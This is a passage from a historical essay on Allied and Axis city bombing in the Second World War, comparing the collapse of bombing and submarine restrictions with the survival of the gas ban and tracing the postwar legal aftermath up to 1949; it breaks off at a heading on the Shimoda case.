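Scientists had by then produced Gee, a radio aid that let a navigator fix his position as far away as the Ruhr. The Air Staff expected the Germans to learn to jam it within six months and wanted to use it before then. On 14 February 1942 it sent Bomber Command a new directive, which made the primary object the morale of the enemy civil population, "in particular, of the industrial workers". Essen was the first target listed, followed by Duisburg, Düsseldorf and Cologne. In *Area bombing*, Laurence Rees remarks that before the war the British government would have thought such an instruction contrary to international law.

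An appendix gave an industrial reason for listing each town, such as its dockyards or aircraft works. Portal worried that somebody might mistake these for the targets, so the next day he told his deputy that the aiming points had to be "the built-up areas" and not the dockyards or aircraft factories. Harris took over Bomber Command a week later and inherited the policy for which people mostly remember him.

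On 30 March Cherwell sent Churchill a page of calculations in support. In British towns, each ton of bombs dropped on a built-up area had made between 100 and 200 people homeless. He expected each new bomber to drop about forty tons before it was lost, and Britain to build 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. If half the bombs hit the fifty-eight largest German towns, they would destroy the homes of about a third of the German people. Cherwell wrote that people seemed to mind losing a house more than losing friends "or even relatives".

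Sir Henry Tizard, another senior government scientist, accepted the method of the calculation but disputed its inputs. He expected 7,000 bombers rather than 10,000, thought a quarter of the bombs might find a town rather than half, and pointed out that the estimate assumed the loss of every aircraft built. On his figures, about 50,000 tons would reach the targets, too little to be decisive. Cherwell's minute is dated two days after Harris bombed Lübeck and six weeks after the directive, although Defense Media Network describes Harris as seizing on the proposal before the raid. Cherwell did not start area bombing, but he helped to defend it against the Admiralty and others who wanted the aircraft.

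### From Lübeck to Dresden

Harris needed a success, and he could get one at Lübeck, an old Baltic port. It had little industrial importance, but its centre was full of timbered houses, and Harris later described it as more like a firelighter than a human habitation. On the night of 28 March 1942 his crews burned much of the old town. Webster and Frankland treat Lübeck's inclusion in the February directive as a sign of how far a town might become a target mainly because it was easy to destroy.

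Two months later Harris assembled 1,047 aircraft, many of them from training units, and sent them to Cologne in a single night. He chose the number partly to impress newspapers and ministers, and it helped end talk of breaking up his force. The raid killed less than a fiftieth as many people as the later bombing of Hamburg, because Cologne's wide streets kept the fires from joining up.

By July 1943 Bomber Command had ground-scanning radar, specialist crews who marked the target with coloured flares, and strips of foil that jammed German radar. On the night of 27 July, in hot, dry weather, more than 700 bombers dropped a dense mixture of high explosive and incendiaries on crowded working-class districts of Hamburg. The explosives broke roofs and windows and kept firemen under cover, while the incendiaries lit thousands of small fires inside the buildings. As these fires merged, the rising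 hot air drew in winds that fed the fire and were strong enough to uproot trees. Many people died in their shelters from heat and carbon monoxide.

Dresden burned in the same way on the night of 13 February 1945, and American bombers attacked it over the next two days. Nazi officials inflated the death toll for propaganda, and figures of 100,000 or more still circulate. After years of studying the records, a commission of historians concluded in 2010 that the raids had killed up to 25,000 people, DW reports.

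| Raid | Bombs dropped | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Lübeck, 28–29 March 1942 | 300 tons (Defense Media Network) | about 320 |
| Cologne, 30–31 May 1942 | about 1,450 tons | about 480 |
| Hamburg, 24 July–3 August 1943 | over 8,000 tons in four British night raids | about 34,000 to 40,000 |
| Dresden, 13–15 February 1945 | about 3,900 tons, a third of it American | up to 25,000 |
| Tokyo, 9–10 March 1945 | about 1,670 tons | about 80,000 to over 100,000 |

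Tonnage is a poor guide to the number of deaths, which depended more on whether the fires merged. Crews dropped less than half as much on Dresden as on Hamburg over the whole series of raids, and even less on Tokyo, where the most people died.

The argument from inaccuracy also gets weaker as the war goes on, and poor aim explains the bombing of Lübeck in 1942 much better than that of Dresden in 1945. In 1942 Bomber Command more or less had to choose between bombing towns and not bombing Germany. In the spring of 1944, however, its crews were ordered to attack railway yards in France, where the government wanted to limit civilian deaths, and they did so far more accurately than Harris had predicted. By that autumn they could wreck oil plants at night. Harris still sent more than half his bombs to cities in the last three months of 1944, and he quarrelled with Portal, who wanted more of them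 used against oil targets.

### The American bombers in Europe

The United States Army Air Forces entered the war with a different doctrine, which was to fly by day, at high altitude, and use an advanced bombsight to destroy a few industries on which the German economy depended. They also believed that a formation of heavily armed bombers could defend itself, as the British had until December 1939. In August 1943 they lost 60 of 376 bombers in a double attack on Regensburg and the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt. In October they returned to Schweinfurt and lost another 60 of 291.

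The Americans continued to bomb by day. From the end of 1943 they had the Mustang, a fighter that could fly to Berlin with extra fuel tanks and beat the German fighters it met there. Portal had thought such an aircraft impossible, and its engine was of British design. The German day-fighter force never recovered from the battles that followed.

The weather was harder to overcome. Clouds covered northern Germany for much of the year, and commanders under pressure to keep attacking began to bomb through them with radar. A radar operator could tell a city from open country, or land from water, but could rarely pick out one factory. On cloudy days the practical target was therefore the middle of a city, which reports usually described as a railway yard. On perhaps most of their missions in the last winter, the Americans enlarged their target because of cloud, as the British had done because of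 darkness. The Americans still preferred precise targets when they could see them, and this made a difference, but it did not protect people in Berlin on 3 February 1945, when nearly a thousand American bombers attacked the centre of the city.

*Area bombing directive* summarises a post-war American investigation, which found that about 20 per cent of the bombs aimed at precision targets had fallen within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. A circle of that radius covers 0.11 square miles, almost the same area as the factory in the earlier example. One bomb in five was far better than one in 2,400, but in a city the other four usually fell on residential streets.

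### Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki

The United States again began with precision bombing in its campaign against Japan. From November 1944, its new B-29 bombers flew from the Mariana Islands to attack aircraft factories from around 30,000 feet. Winds of well over 100 miles an hour blew the bombs off course, and clouds hid the targets. In January 1945, General Curtis LeMay replaced the commander who had persisted with precision bombing. LeMay stripped most of the guns from his aircraft and sent the bombers to attack at night, at low altitude, with incendiaries.

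On the night of 9 March 1945, 279 B-29s bombed the wooden districts of eastern Tokyo. The crews marked out a residential area with fires and then bombed inside it. They burned nearly 16 square miles and made about a million people homeless. Over the next five months LeMay's force burned more than sixty other Japanese cities.

Technical problems partly explain the fire raids on Japan. Precision bombing had failed in the wind and cloud, and LeMay was looking for something that worked. But American planners had already been studying how to burn Japanese cities for years. In 1943 the army built copies of Japanese and German workers' housing in the Utah desert, down to the furniture, to test incendiaries on them. The failures over the aircraft factories probably brought the fire raids forward and gave LeMay a free hand.

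The atomic bombs followed in August. The committee that chose the targets wanted a large urban area undamaged by earlier raids, so that the bomb's effect would be clear. At Hiroshima the crew aimed at a bridge near the city centre. By the end of 1945, between 70,000 and 140,000 people had died at Hiroshima and between 40,000 and 70,000 at Nagasaki. Estimates vary because population registers burned and people continued to die from radiation for months.

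Franklin Roosevelt, who had asked five governments in 1939 never to bomb civilians, was still president when American bombers burned Tokyo. His opinion had shifted early. Based on a conversation in June 1941, Webster and Frankland list him among those who encouraged the British to think that bombing would break the Germans. In January 1943 he told Congress that the Nazis and Fascists "have asked for it" and were going to get it. His government had not strictly broken a pledge, because the United States had promised nothing in 1939 and the appeal had never gone to Japan. But Roosevelt had described such bombing as inhuman barbarism without making an exception for any country.

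### Calling a city a military objective

In October 1942 Slessor, now responsible for policy, set out where the Air Staff's pre-war rules still applied. Over France and other occupied countries, crews had to attack identifiable military objectives and take reasonable care to spare civilians, much as Chamberlain had said in 1938. Over Germany, Italy and Japan these rules did not apply, because the enemy had adopted unrestricted air warfare, and crews were bound only by the Red Cross conventions.

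This came close to a claim of reprisal, but with no limit of time or scale. The historian Tami Biddle, interviewed for *Morality of British area bombing*, finds that the Mannheim raid of December 1940 already reflected a similar mixture of recognising that attacking the city was all Bomber Command could do and wanting to give the Germans "a dose of their own medicine".

In public, ministers gave a different account. The Air Ministry's *Bomber Command* (1941), a cheap illustrated book for the public, titled its chapter on the raids "The Attack on Nazi Industry". In March 1943 the Labour member Richard Stokes asked whether British airmen had orders to bomb areas rather than purely military targets. The air secretary, Sir Archibald Sinclair, replied that the targets were always military, but bombing them at night necessarily meant bombing the area around them. That had been the policy in 1940,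 but the 1942 directive and Portal's note had since made the area around the dockyard the aiming point.

The private and public explanations were inconsistent, because a government that attacks only military objectives does not need to justify its bombing as reprisal. Harris disliked the evasion, and in October 1943 he asked the Air Ministry to say openly that the aim was the destruction of German cities and "the killing of German workers". The ministry refused. Sinclair had reason to fear that a plain statement would bring condemnation from the churches, which might trouble the crews.

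A serious argument for area bombing was that German workers made the weapons, most lived close to where they worked, and those who lost their homes would miss shifts. Workers' housing is a military objective if that term covers anything whose destruction helps to win the war. The closed list in Article 24 would have excluded housing, but no state had adopted that list. Dresden had arms factories and an important railway junction, which defenders of the raid have cited ever since. But the British crews had orders to bomb a sector of the old city, and most of the factories lay outside it.

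American officials also stretched the idea of a military objective. LeMay and others argued that much Japanese war work was done in small workshops among houses, which was partly true, though large factories had taken over a good deal of it by 1945. When President Truman announced the atomic attack, he called Hiroshima a military base. The city contained an army headquarters and tens of thousands of soldiers, but the soldiers were a small part of the population and the bomb was not aimed at them.

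Churchill came closest to admitting that terror was an aim of the bombing. On 28 March 1945 he wrote to the chiefs of staff that the time had come to review the bombing of German cities "simply for the sake of increasing the terror, though under other pretexts". Portal objected, and Churchill replaced the minute with a milder one that did not mention terror.

### Bishop Bell and other critics

The best-known protest came from George Bell, the Bishop of Chichester, in the House of Lords on 9 February 1944. Bell was not a pacifist and had helped the German churches' opposition to Hitler. According to Hansard, he told the Lords that his question troubled people who championed the Allied cause as resolutely as any of them. *The morality of dropping bombs*, an extract from the speech, accepts that concentrated attacks on industrial and military objectives were legitimate and that they would kill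 civilians. Bell objected to destroying a whole town on the grounds that it contained some of these objectives.

Article 24 and the 1938 principles had tried to draw this distinction. British Official Wireless' *Bombing of Towns*, a news report of the debate, records that Bell reminded the government of the declaration it had made with France in September 1939. He also answered those who pointed to Warsaw, Rotterdam and Coventry. In a passage Time quoted, he said that Hitler was a barbarian and that no decent person on the Allied side wanted to "make him our pattern".

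Phillips (2024), in *Eighty years ago this week the morality and heritage politics of bombing*, recounts that Cosmo Lang, the conservative former Archbishop of Canterbury, supported Bell and deplored the public's delight in the raids. Lord Cranborne replied for the government that German raids had been pure terror and British ones were not. Four months earlier, Harris had asked the Air Ministry to announce a policy very like the one Cranborne denied.

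Cartoonists mocked Bell. Warner (2023), in *George Bell rose above national interests*, writes that before the speech people had expected him to rise to higher office, but he never did. The speech is probably the reason, though this can't be proved because Bell had already irritated the government. The writer Vera Brittain met more open hostility, especially in the United States, when she published a detailed attack on area bombing the same year. Stokes continued to ask questions in the Commons, and Sinclair gave the same answer each time.

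Other critics had no moral objection but thought the bombers should be used elsewhere. In March 1942 the Admiralty, facing heavy merchant shipping losses, asked whether it was right to devote so many aircraft to doing to Germany what Germany had done to Britain "with such inconclusive results". The physiologist A. V. Hill told the Commons that the worst month of the Blitz had reduced production by about as much as the Easter holidays. These critics had more influence than Bell because they were asking for something the government also wanted, and they won a few squadrons for the war at sea. Neither they nor Bell persuaded the government to change the targets in Germany.

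### Deaths and military effect

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a team of civilian and military investigators, estimated that bombing killed about 300,000 German civilians, wounded 780,000 and left 7.5 million homeless. Many later estimates of the dead are higher, around 350,000 to 400,000 or more. In Japan, conventional and atomic raids together killed at least 330,000 people by the survey's figures, and perhaps half a million. German bombs and missiles killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain, and Allied bombs killed more than 50,000 in France, which the Allies were trying to free. Bomber Command lost over 55,000 airmen.

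Cherwell's prediction about morale failed. The survey found that bombing seriously depressed the Germans and left many apathetic and defeatist, so Churchill was wrong to think it might simply stiffen their resolve. But in a police state they still went to work, and they did not force their government to make peace. German arms output roughly tripled between early 1942 and the summer of 1944, while Harris was burning the cities where much of it was made.

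That increase is weaker evidence than it looks, because output might have grown faster without the raids. The economic historian Adam Tooze argues that British attacks on the Ruhr in the spring of 1943 stopped the growth of German arms production for months. The raids also forced Germany to keep thousands of heavy guns and most of its fighters at home, away from the Russian front. Tizard had foreseen this benefit in 1942 but thought a much smaller campaign would secure it. Webster and Frankland criticised the early years of the campaign but still judged that the British and American bombers together were of "decisive importance" in Germany's defeat.

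Most scholars of the campaign agree that the attacks on oil and transport in 1944 and 1945 did the greatest damage. Aviation fuel ran so short that German pilots could barely train, and factories that still had machines could not get coal. The survey gave these attacks much of the credit, and a smaller British survey was more dismissive of area bombing's contribution. Harris had sneered at such targets as "panaceas", and before 1944 he had some reason to, because the oil plan of 1941 had failed badly. But his successes against oil plants in the autumn and winter of 1944–45 were evidence against his policy of bombing cities.

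The effect of bombing on Japan is harder to judge. By the summer of 1945 American submarines and mines had cut off most of its imports, and many factories were idle for lack of materials before bombers burned them. The survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would certainly have surrendered before the end of 1945, and in all probability before 1 November, even without the atomic bombs, a Soviet attack or an invasion. Critics have since shown that its interviews with Japanese leaders supported this conclusion less than it claimed. The emperor mentioned the new bomb when he announced the surrender on 15 August, but the Soviet Union had declared war on Japan a week earlier, and historians still disagree about whether the bomb or the Soviet declaration did more to change his ministers' minds.

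## Why the gas ban held in the same war and the bombing rules did not

The air forces that burned Hamburg and Tokyo could have used poison gas but did not. Most people in 1939 expected bombers to drop gas as well as explosives. Giulio Douhet and the American airman Billy Mitchell had both wanted gas used in air attacks, and in 1927 the Labour MP Ellen Wilkinson told the Commons that chemical bombs would leave cities "utterly uninhabitable". By the end of September 1938 the British government had handed out about 38 million gas masks. Governments feared both kinds of attack on their cities, yet during the war the same governments kept the ban on using gas and abandoned the restrictions on bombing.

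Like the bombing rules, the treaty rule against submarines sinking merchant ships without warning failed, even though nearly every naval power had accepted it.

### From Washington to the Geneva Protocol

Gas nearly got the same kind of rule as bombing. In January 1922 a subcommittee of experts at the Washington conference reported that nobody could supervise research into new war gases, and that nobody could restrict manufacture because several of the gases had growing peacetime uses. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, quotes the experts' view that the only practicable limit was to prohibit gas "against cities and other large bodies of noncombatants". Armies and fleets would have been free to use it on each other. A year later the jurists at The Hague drew a similar distinction for bombs.

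The American delegation rejected this advice, although American experts had helped to write it. The president had given the delegation a civilian advisory committee to represent prominent organisations, and the committee wanted gas abolished. Elihu Root, a former secretary of state, drafted the ban. He conceded that governments might break such promises in war, but he expected public opinion to punish them. He said that opinion could be confused where the facts were disputed, but that it could enforce a rule that was "clear and simple".

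Root's text became Article V of the treaty on submarines and gas that the five powers signed that February. The U.S. State Department's *Unperfected Treaty No. R–6* (1922) shows that the treaty needed all five ratifications and never took effect, because France did not ratify it. France objected to the submarine clauses.

The Americans tried again in 1925, proposing a ban on gas exports at a Geneva conference on the arms trade. The delegates thought it practically impossible to tell industrial chemicals from those meant for war, the same problem of convertibility that had defeated limits on aircraft. States without a chemical industry also objected that a trade ban would leave them with no gas while the large producers made as much as they liked. The conference gave up on controlling the trade and instead prohibited the use of gas, using the wording from Washington. Poland had bacteriological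 warfare added. The one-page Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925 lets states make and store gas and provides for no inspections.

Several powers weakened the Geneva Protocol further when they ratified it. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it bound them only towards other parties, and that it would cease to bind them if an enemy or an enemy's ally used gas first. NTI's *Geneva Protocol* concludes that such reservations turned the treaty into an agreement not to use gas first. The Soviet Union became a party in 1928 and Britain in 1930, but the United States did not until 1975, according to the list in another copy of the *Geneva Protocol*. Japan also signed but did not ratify until long after the war. On paper, the gas ban depended on reciprocity as much as the bombing pledges of 1939 did, and it did not bind two of the main belligerents.

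### Gas from 1935 to 1945

Italy, which had ratified the Protocol, used gas within months of invading Ethiopia in October 1935. Its aircraft bombed and sprayed soldiers and villagers with mustard gas, which burns the skin and lungs. Ethiopia had just joined the Protocol, so the rule plainly applied. Italy at first denied the attacks, then defended them as a reprisal for the killing of a captured airman. Ethiopia had few masks and no gas to retaliate with. The League had imposed economic sanctions in response to the invasion itself, but they did not cover oil, and the League lifted them in July 1936.

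Japan used gas extensively in China. According to *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China*, its army had secretly begun production in 1929 on an island in Hiroshima prefecture. Far Outliers' *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare* (2005), a blog extract, says that in July 1940 Emperor Hirohito approved a request to let the commander in southern China use gas. A year later, when the army moved into southern French Indochina, the chief of staff forbade it. The extract presumes this was because the high command feared retaliation by Western powers. That inference seems sound, because Japan had the same weapons and the same legal position in both places.

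In 1942 Roosevelt threatened "retaliation in kind and in full measure" if Japan kept using gas, and the US Army's Chemical Warfare Bulletin (1942) printed those words on its cover. He never carried out the threat, although Chinese reports of gas attacks continued. *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* also finds that American conduct sometimes conflicted with the declared policy of automatic retaliation. In June 1943 Roosevelt promised that the United States would not use gas unless its enemies used it first.

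In Europe neither side used gas on the battlefield on any large scale, though Soviet survivors described German troops gassing people hiding in quarries near Kerch in 1942. Germany had a great advantage without realising it, because its chemists had discovered nerve agents, which were far deadlier than anything the Allies had. By 1945 it had made some 12,000 tons of one of them, tabun. By post-war accounts, when Hitler asked about gas in 1943, the chemist Otto Ambros told him that the Allies could make more of the older gases than Germany could and probably knew about nerve agents too, though they did not.

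Hitler is unlikely to have held back from gas warfare out of disgust, since his government used gas during the war to murder well over two million people, most of them Jews, in camps and sealed vans.

Britain came close to using gas first. In June 1940 General Dill, the head of the army, proposed spraying mustard gas on German troops if they landed on British beaches. One of his officers objected that some people would begin to wonder whether it mattered which side won. Dill withdrew the proposal, but Churchill liked the idea and the preparations went ahead. If the Germans had landed, Britain would probably have broken a treaty it had ratified.

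An accident in December 1943 might have started a gas war. In the Italian port of Bari, German bombers sank an American ship that was secretly carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs for use in retaliation. The gas injured more than 600 servicemen and killed over 80 of them, along with an unknown number of townspeople. The Allies tried to keep the accident secret, partly because they feared Germany would think they were about to use gas.

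In July 1944, with flying bombs falling on London, Churchill asked his staff to consider drenching German cities with gas. He pointed out that in the previous war everybody had used gas and thought the bombing of open cities forbidden, while now the reverse was true, and he called the change "simply a question of fashion". The planners replied that gas would slow the Allied armies in France and expose London to retaliation, without being decisive. Churchill complained that he could not make head against "the parsons and the warriors at the same time", but he gave way.

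### The submarine rules

The 1922 treaty also declared that no warship, including a submarine, could destroy a merchant vessel without first moving the crew and passengers to safety. A submarine that couldn't do this had to let the ship go. Anyone who broke the rules could stand trial as if for piracy. Article IV banned submarine attacks on merchant shipping outright, because of the "practical impossibility" of making them lawfully. A submarine has no room for a merchant crew, and if it surfaces to give a warning, a single hidden gun on the merchant ship can sink it.

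France's refusal to ratify ended that ban, but the rule about crews survived in the London Naval Treaty of 1930 and in a separate protocol of 1936. Germany joined the protocol almost at once, and the United States and Japan were also parties. A submarine could attack without warning only if the merchant ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted search.

On the first day of Britain's war, a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning, killing more than a hundred people. The submarine's captain had mistaken the liner for an armed merchant cruiser and was acting against Hitler's orders. Germany denied responsibility and blamed Churchill, much as it later blamed the Allies for Freiburg. The restrictions on submarine attacks then ended in stages. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, which the Germans treated as taking part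 in the war. Hitler loosened the rules that same month, and in August 1940 Germany announced that it would sink ships on sight in a wide zone around Britain.

Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. American submarines went on to sink more than a thousand Japanese merchant ships.

Ratification cannot explain why the gas ban held and the bombing rules did not. The United States and Japan broke a submarine rule they had both ratified, yet they did not use gas on each other, although neither had ratified the Geneva Protocol.

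### Simple lines

The economist Thomas Schelling offered the best-known explanation in *Arms and Influence* (1966). He argued that enemies who cannot negotiate may still settle on the same limit if it stands out from the others. "No gas" is such a limit, while "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and in what circumstances, which each side will answer differently.

Bombing in 1940 fits Schelling's account well. Once both sides had accepted the bombing of docks and railways, nothing obvious separated a dock from the streets around it, and the only simple limit left was to spare the two capitals. Japan's use of gas in China also escalated as Schelling would have expected, from tear gas to mustard gas.

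The earlier history of gas also supports him. In 1899 several powers had banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. Morrow (2009) records in *The Laws of War as an International Institution* that when Germany released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, it claimed to have broken no rule because the gas came from cylinders. By 1918 both sides were firing gas shells. The 1925 text ruled out Germany's argument by covering "all analogous liquids, materials or devices".

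But the submarine rule failed even though it was simple. Its exceptions help explain why Germany and Britain gradually came to break it, each citing the other's conduct, but they do not explain the American order of December 1941, which everyone in the navy could see broke the rule.

### Military usefulness

That order looks more like confirmation of Royse's view that no power gives up an effective weapon to its own disadvantage. Japan depended on imports, and a submarine that obeyed the rules could do little to stop them. Britain needed its bombers almost as badly after June 1940. Gas was much less useful because it depended on the wind, masks gave good protection, and contaminated ground slowed an advancing army. Incendiary and high-explosive bombs already did most of what gas might have done to cities.

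This is probably the largest part of the answer, but it does not explain why gas went unused at moments when it would have been useful. General Omar Bradley, who commanded the American troops in Normandy, later wrote that even a light sprinkling of gas on Omaha Beach might have cost them their foothold, yet Germany did not use it there. Fear of retaliation, which Quester used to explain the early restraint in bombing, seems a better explanation for that day, since German cities were by then nearly defenceless against air attack. It also fits the use of gas in Ethiopia and China, where the victims could not retaliate.

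However, fear of retaliation did not protect cities from bombs, even though both sides could retaliate and did. This is probably because a government could start bombing with nine aircraft over a few railway yards and hope the enemy would not bomb cities in response. No government could expect the same restraint after a small gas attack.

A related explanation is that gas was a dedicated weapon, while the bomber was a general-purpose machine. This is more convincing about wartime use than about manufacture, where it is wrong. Chlorine and phosgene were ordinary industrial chemicals, and the delegates at Geneva found them as hard to control as airliners. In wartime, however, an air force needed bombers to attack airfields and troop columns whatever it thought about bombing cities, so it always had the aircraft and trained crews available. Under the Protocol, a stock of gas had no lawful use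 except retaliation. Submarines fall in between, because navies needed them against warships and could send them against merchant ships with a single order.

### Military culture and stigma

Jeffrey Legro tested his theory on the same three kinds of warfare in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995). He argued that a military service's shared beliefs about how to fight decide what it trains and equips for, and so what it can offer its government in war. The Royal Air Force had believed in bombing industry for twenty years. The German submarine arm had prepared to attack trade. The British and German armies associated gas with the trench warfare they wanted to avoid, and neglected it.

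Legro's theory explains Britain's bombing and Germany's submarines better than the treaties do, but it fits other cases less well. The Luftwaffe, trained mainly to support the army, bombed London for months. The US Navy had taught its submarine captains to hunt warships, yet it ordered them to attack merchant shipping on its first day of war. Dill, who proposed using gas in 1940, headed an army that supposedly disliked it. A service's culture may determine what it does first but matter less once its government is desperate or sees a chance of a large gain.

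Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that gas was put in a class of its own, even though shells killed far more people, because of a stigma that built up over time. The stigma drew on much older prohibitions of poison and on the treaties themselves. Because of it, decisions to use gas went up to heads of government and needed special justification. The officer who objected to Dill's paper was expressing this stigma, and Churchill grudgingly acknowledged it in his remark about "parsons". Price also observes that the taboo was tied to ideas of civilisation, which may be one reason Italy felt able to gas Ethiopians.

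Zanders gives reason to doubt that revulsion against gas preceded the ban. He argues that by 1918 soldiers regarded gas as one nuisance among many, along with rats and rain. Defenders of gas called it humane because only 6,062 of the 180,983 British soldiers officially listed as gassed had died, although those statistics left out whole categories of casualties. This weakens Price's argument less than it might seem to, because he holds that people created the stigma, partly through the ban.

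Submarines are a harder test for the argument that stigma preserved the gas ban. According to a talk abstract published by Princeton's school of public affairs, people condemned both gas and submarines as barbaric during the First World War, yet only the efforts to ban gas succeeded. German submarine attacks helped to bring the United States into that war in 1917, but the US Navy adopted the same practice in 1941 without much public protest. Roosevelt had likewise called the bombing of civilians barbarous in 1939. All three practices carried a stigma before the war, but it lasted only where leaders had little to gain from ignoring it.

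### Morrow's data

James Morrow, an American political scientist, and his colleague Hyeran Jo compared many more wars, covering interstate wars from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. They recorded each state's conduct towards each enemy in nine areas, including gas, bombing and conduct at sea. They scored violations from one to four for seriousness and again for frequency, then used the two scores to sort conduct into four levels, from full compliance to none. Of the 947 cases with evidence, 41 per cent showed full compliance and 6 per cent showed none.

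Morrow then estimated how far a state's conduct depended on its enemy's conduct, ratification and other factors, correcting for the two sides' influence on each other. Where both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, they matched each other's violations 28 to 162 per cent more closely, depending on the comparison. They also complied fully somewhat more often. Ratification by one side alone made a difference only for democracies. When one side broke a rule first, there was about a five-in-six chance that the other would break it within five days, though the data do not show whether the second side meant to retaliate.

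The subject of the rule mattered at least as much as any of this. Gas had the best compliance record of the eight subjects in the main analysis, the high seas came third, bombing fourth and the treatment of civilians last. Morrow's explanation is that soldiers cannot use gas until their commanders issue it, whereas a pilot or a ship's captain can break the rules alone, and any soldier with a rifle can shoot a prisoner. Unauthorised violations make it hard for an enemy to tell whether a government is still trying to comply.

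Morrow's explanation fits the lost crews over Freiburg and London and the captain who sank the *Athenia*. But the order of February 1942 to attack the morale of German workers did not come from a confused crew, and neither did the American submarine order. By Morrow's own figures, the worst violations were usually state policy. His explanation therefore accounts better for how restraint begins to fail than for why governments went on to abandon it.

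The good record of compliance with the gas ban is also partly due to how the data were coded. If specialist histories did not mention gas in a war, the researchers counted a state as complying, even if it owned none, because they assumed it could have made some. But they excluded states without an air force from the bombing figures. The compliance figures for gas therefore include many wars in which nobody was in a position to use it.

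Morrow also found little sign that states answered a violation on one subject with a violation on another, which bears on Churchill's minute of 1944. The burning of cities did not by itself release governments from the ban on gas, and governments mostly do not seem to have thought it did.

### The three cases compared

| | Gas | City bombing | Submarines against merchant ships |
|---|---|---|---|
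| Treaty in 1939 | Yes, but not binding on the US or Japan | None | Yes, binding on the main naval powers |
| Line visible to both sides | Clear | Blurred by mixed targets and poor aim | Fairly clear, with disputed exceptions |
| Cost of obeying | Low for most of the war | High for Britain after June 1940 | High for Germany and the US |
| Lawful uses of the same equipment | Retaliation only | Many | Attacks on warships |
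| Military culture | Armies mostly against | RAF in favour, Luftwaffe less so | German navy in favour, US Navy trained for warships |
| Stigma before the war | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Who could start a breach | High command | A single crew | A single captain |
| Result | Held between powers able to retaliate | Failed in stages | Failed in stages for Germany, at once for the US |

These three cases show that a ratified treaty was neither necessary for restraint nor sufficient to produce it, and that strong public condemnation was not sufficient either. They cannot show which of the remaining differences mattered most, because gas had nearly all the advantages together. The ban on gas drew the clearest line, states gave up the least by obeying it, and senior leaders controlled the weapon's use most tightly. Separating these factors would require a very useful weapon that was also subject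 to a simple, absolute ban. The submarine came closest to that, but only in Article IV of the 1922 treaty, which never took effect.

The failure of the bombing rules may also have helped the gas ban survive, because air forces that were free to use incendiaries had less need of gas. The ban's survival was still uncertain in late May 1945, when General Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, suggested using gas to subdue Japanese troops dug into caves and bunkers. American officers were studying its use in the planned invasion when Japan surrendered.

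## What the failed rules left to the law after 1945

When the war ended, the treaty rules on bombarding towns still dated from 1907. Article 25 of the land war regulations protected undefended towns, and the next two articles required attackers to warn the authorities before most bombardments and to spare hospitals, churches and similar buildings as far as possible. A separate convention covered bombardment by warships. The case that the law had outright forbidden burning cities rested largely on custom, which binds states when they generally follow a practice and believe the law requires it. The 1923 draft, the League principles and the pledges of 1939 were fair evidence of such a belief, but the conduct of the air forces from 1940 onwards was evidence against it. The war crimes trials gave judges a chance to decide which evidence carried more weight.

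### The silence at Nuremberg and Tokyo

The charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried the leading Nazis from November 1945, listed the "wanton destruction of cities, towns or villages" as a war crime. The prosecutors could have applied those words to Warsaw or Coventry, but they charged nobody with unlawful bombing. They accused Hermann Göring of using his air force to wage a war of aggression. The Tokyo tribunal convicted no Japanese leader for the raids on Chinese cities.

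Von Bernstorff and Mensching (2023), in *The dark legacy of Nuremberg*, blame the absence of charges over aerial bombing mainly on the Allies' own record. Robert Jackson, the chief American prosecutor, had warned President Truman before the trial that the Allies were doing "some of the very things" for which they were prosecuting Germans. Telford Taylor, another American prosecutor, later wrote that both sides had bombed too extensively and ruthlessly for either tribunal to take up the issue. In his official report he went further and called the bombing of cities and factories "a recognized part of modern warfare as carried on by all nations". Embarrassment would explain the missing charges without any change in the law, but Taylor's report implied that the law had changed.

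The tribunal handled submarine warfare differently, acknowledging the rules on sinking merchant ships without enforcing them. It found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken these rules but did not base his sentence on this, partly because the American admiral Chester Nimitz had confirmed that the United States did the same in the Pacific from its first day of war.

American judges at Nuremberg discussed bombing in 1948, when they tried leaders of the *Einsatzgruppen*, the units that had shot Jews and others, including families, at close range in the occupied East. The defendants argued that Allied bombs had killed civilians too. The judges rejected the comparison, but in the text reproduced by the Mazal Library they also said that the atomic bomb "was not aimed at noncombatants" and that the only purpose of bombing a nation was to make it surrender. This reasoning comes close to the argument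 for bombing to break civilian morale, and the judges did not need it to convict the defendants.

Lawyers drew different conclusions from the trials. Julius Stone thought the absence of charges significant and accepted attacks on the morale of industrial workers as legitimate. Hersch Lauterpacht doubted that much of the old law survived, but held that states still could not use terror unconnected with a lawful operation. Alfred Verdross denied that the wartime raids had changed the law at all. Von Bernstorff and Mensching argue that the lack of charges itself eroded the rule, because lawyers came to treat what the courts had left unpunished as permitted.

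They are probably right about its effect on later lawyers, but a prosecutor's decision not to bring a charge is not a ruling that the conduct was lawful. Governments had also been stretching the meaning of a military objective for years before any judge could object. The trials neither confirmed nor refuted the claim that a customary rule existed.

### The Geneva Conventions of 1949

Governments had another chance to restrict bombing in 1949, when they met at Geneva to revise the treaties protecting victims of war. National Red Cross societies had proposed a ban on air raids that caused civilian losses, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) left it out of its drafts because it wanted a text that governments would accept. Von Bernstorff and Mensching quote a letter in which the British War Office insisted that the conference include nothing to restrict operations, "particularly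 bombing". Britain and France were still bombing in their colonies. The Soviet Union proposed wider protection for civilians and a ban on nuclear weapons, but many delegates suspected propaganda, and large majorities voted the proposals down.

The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 mostly protects civilians who are in the enemy's hands, such as people under occupation. It would have done little for a family in Hamburg in 1943, because they were not in British hands. The Conventions did protect hospitals, and they let states agree on safety zones. Also in 1949, the United Nations' International Law Commission declined to study the laws of war, partly because the public might think it doubted the UN's ability to keep the peace.

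In 1957 the ICRC offered governments draft rules that included a ban on area bombing. The ICRC described their response as "a crushing silence".

### The Shimoda case

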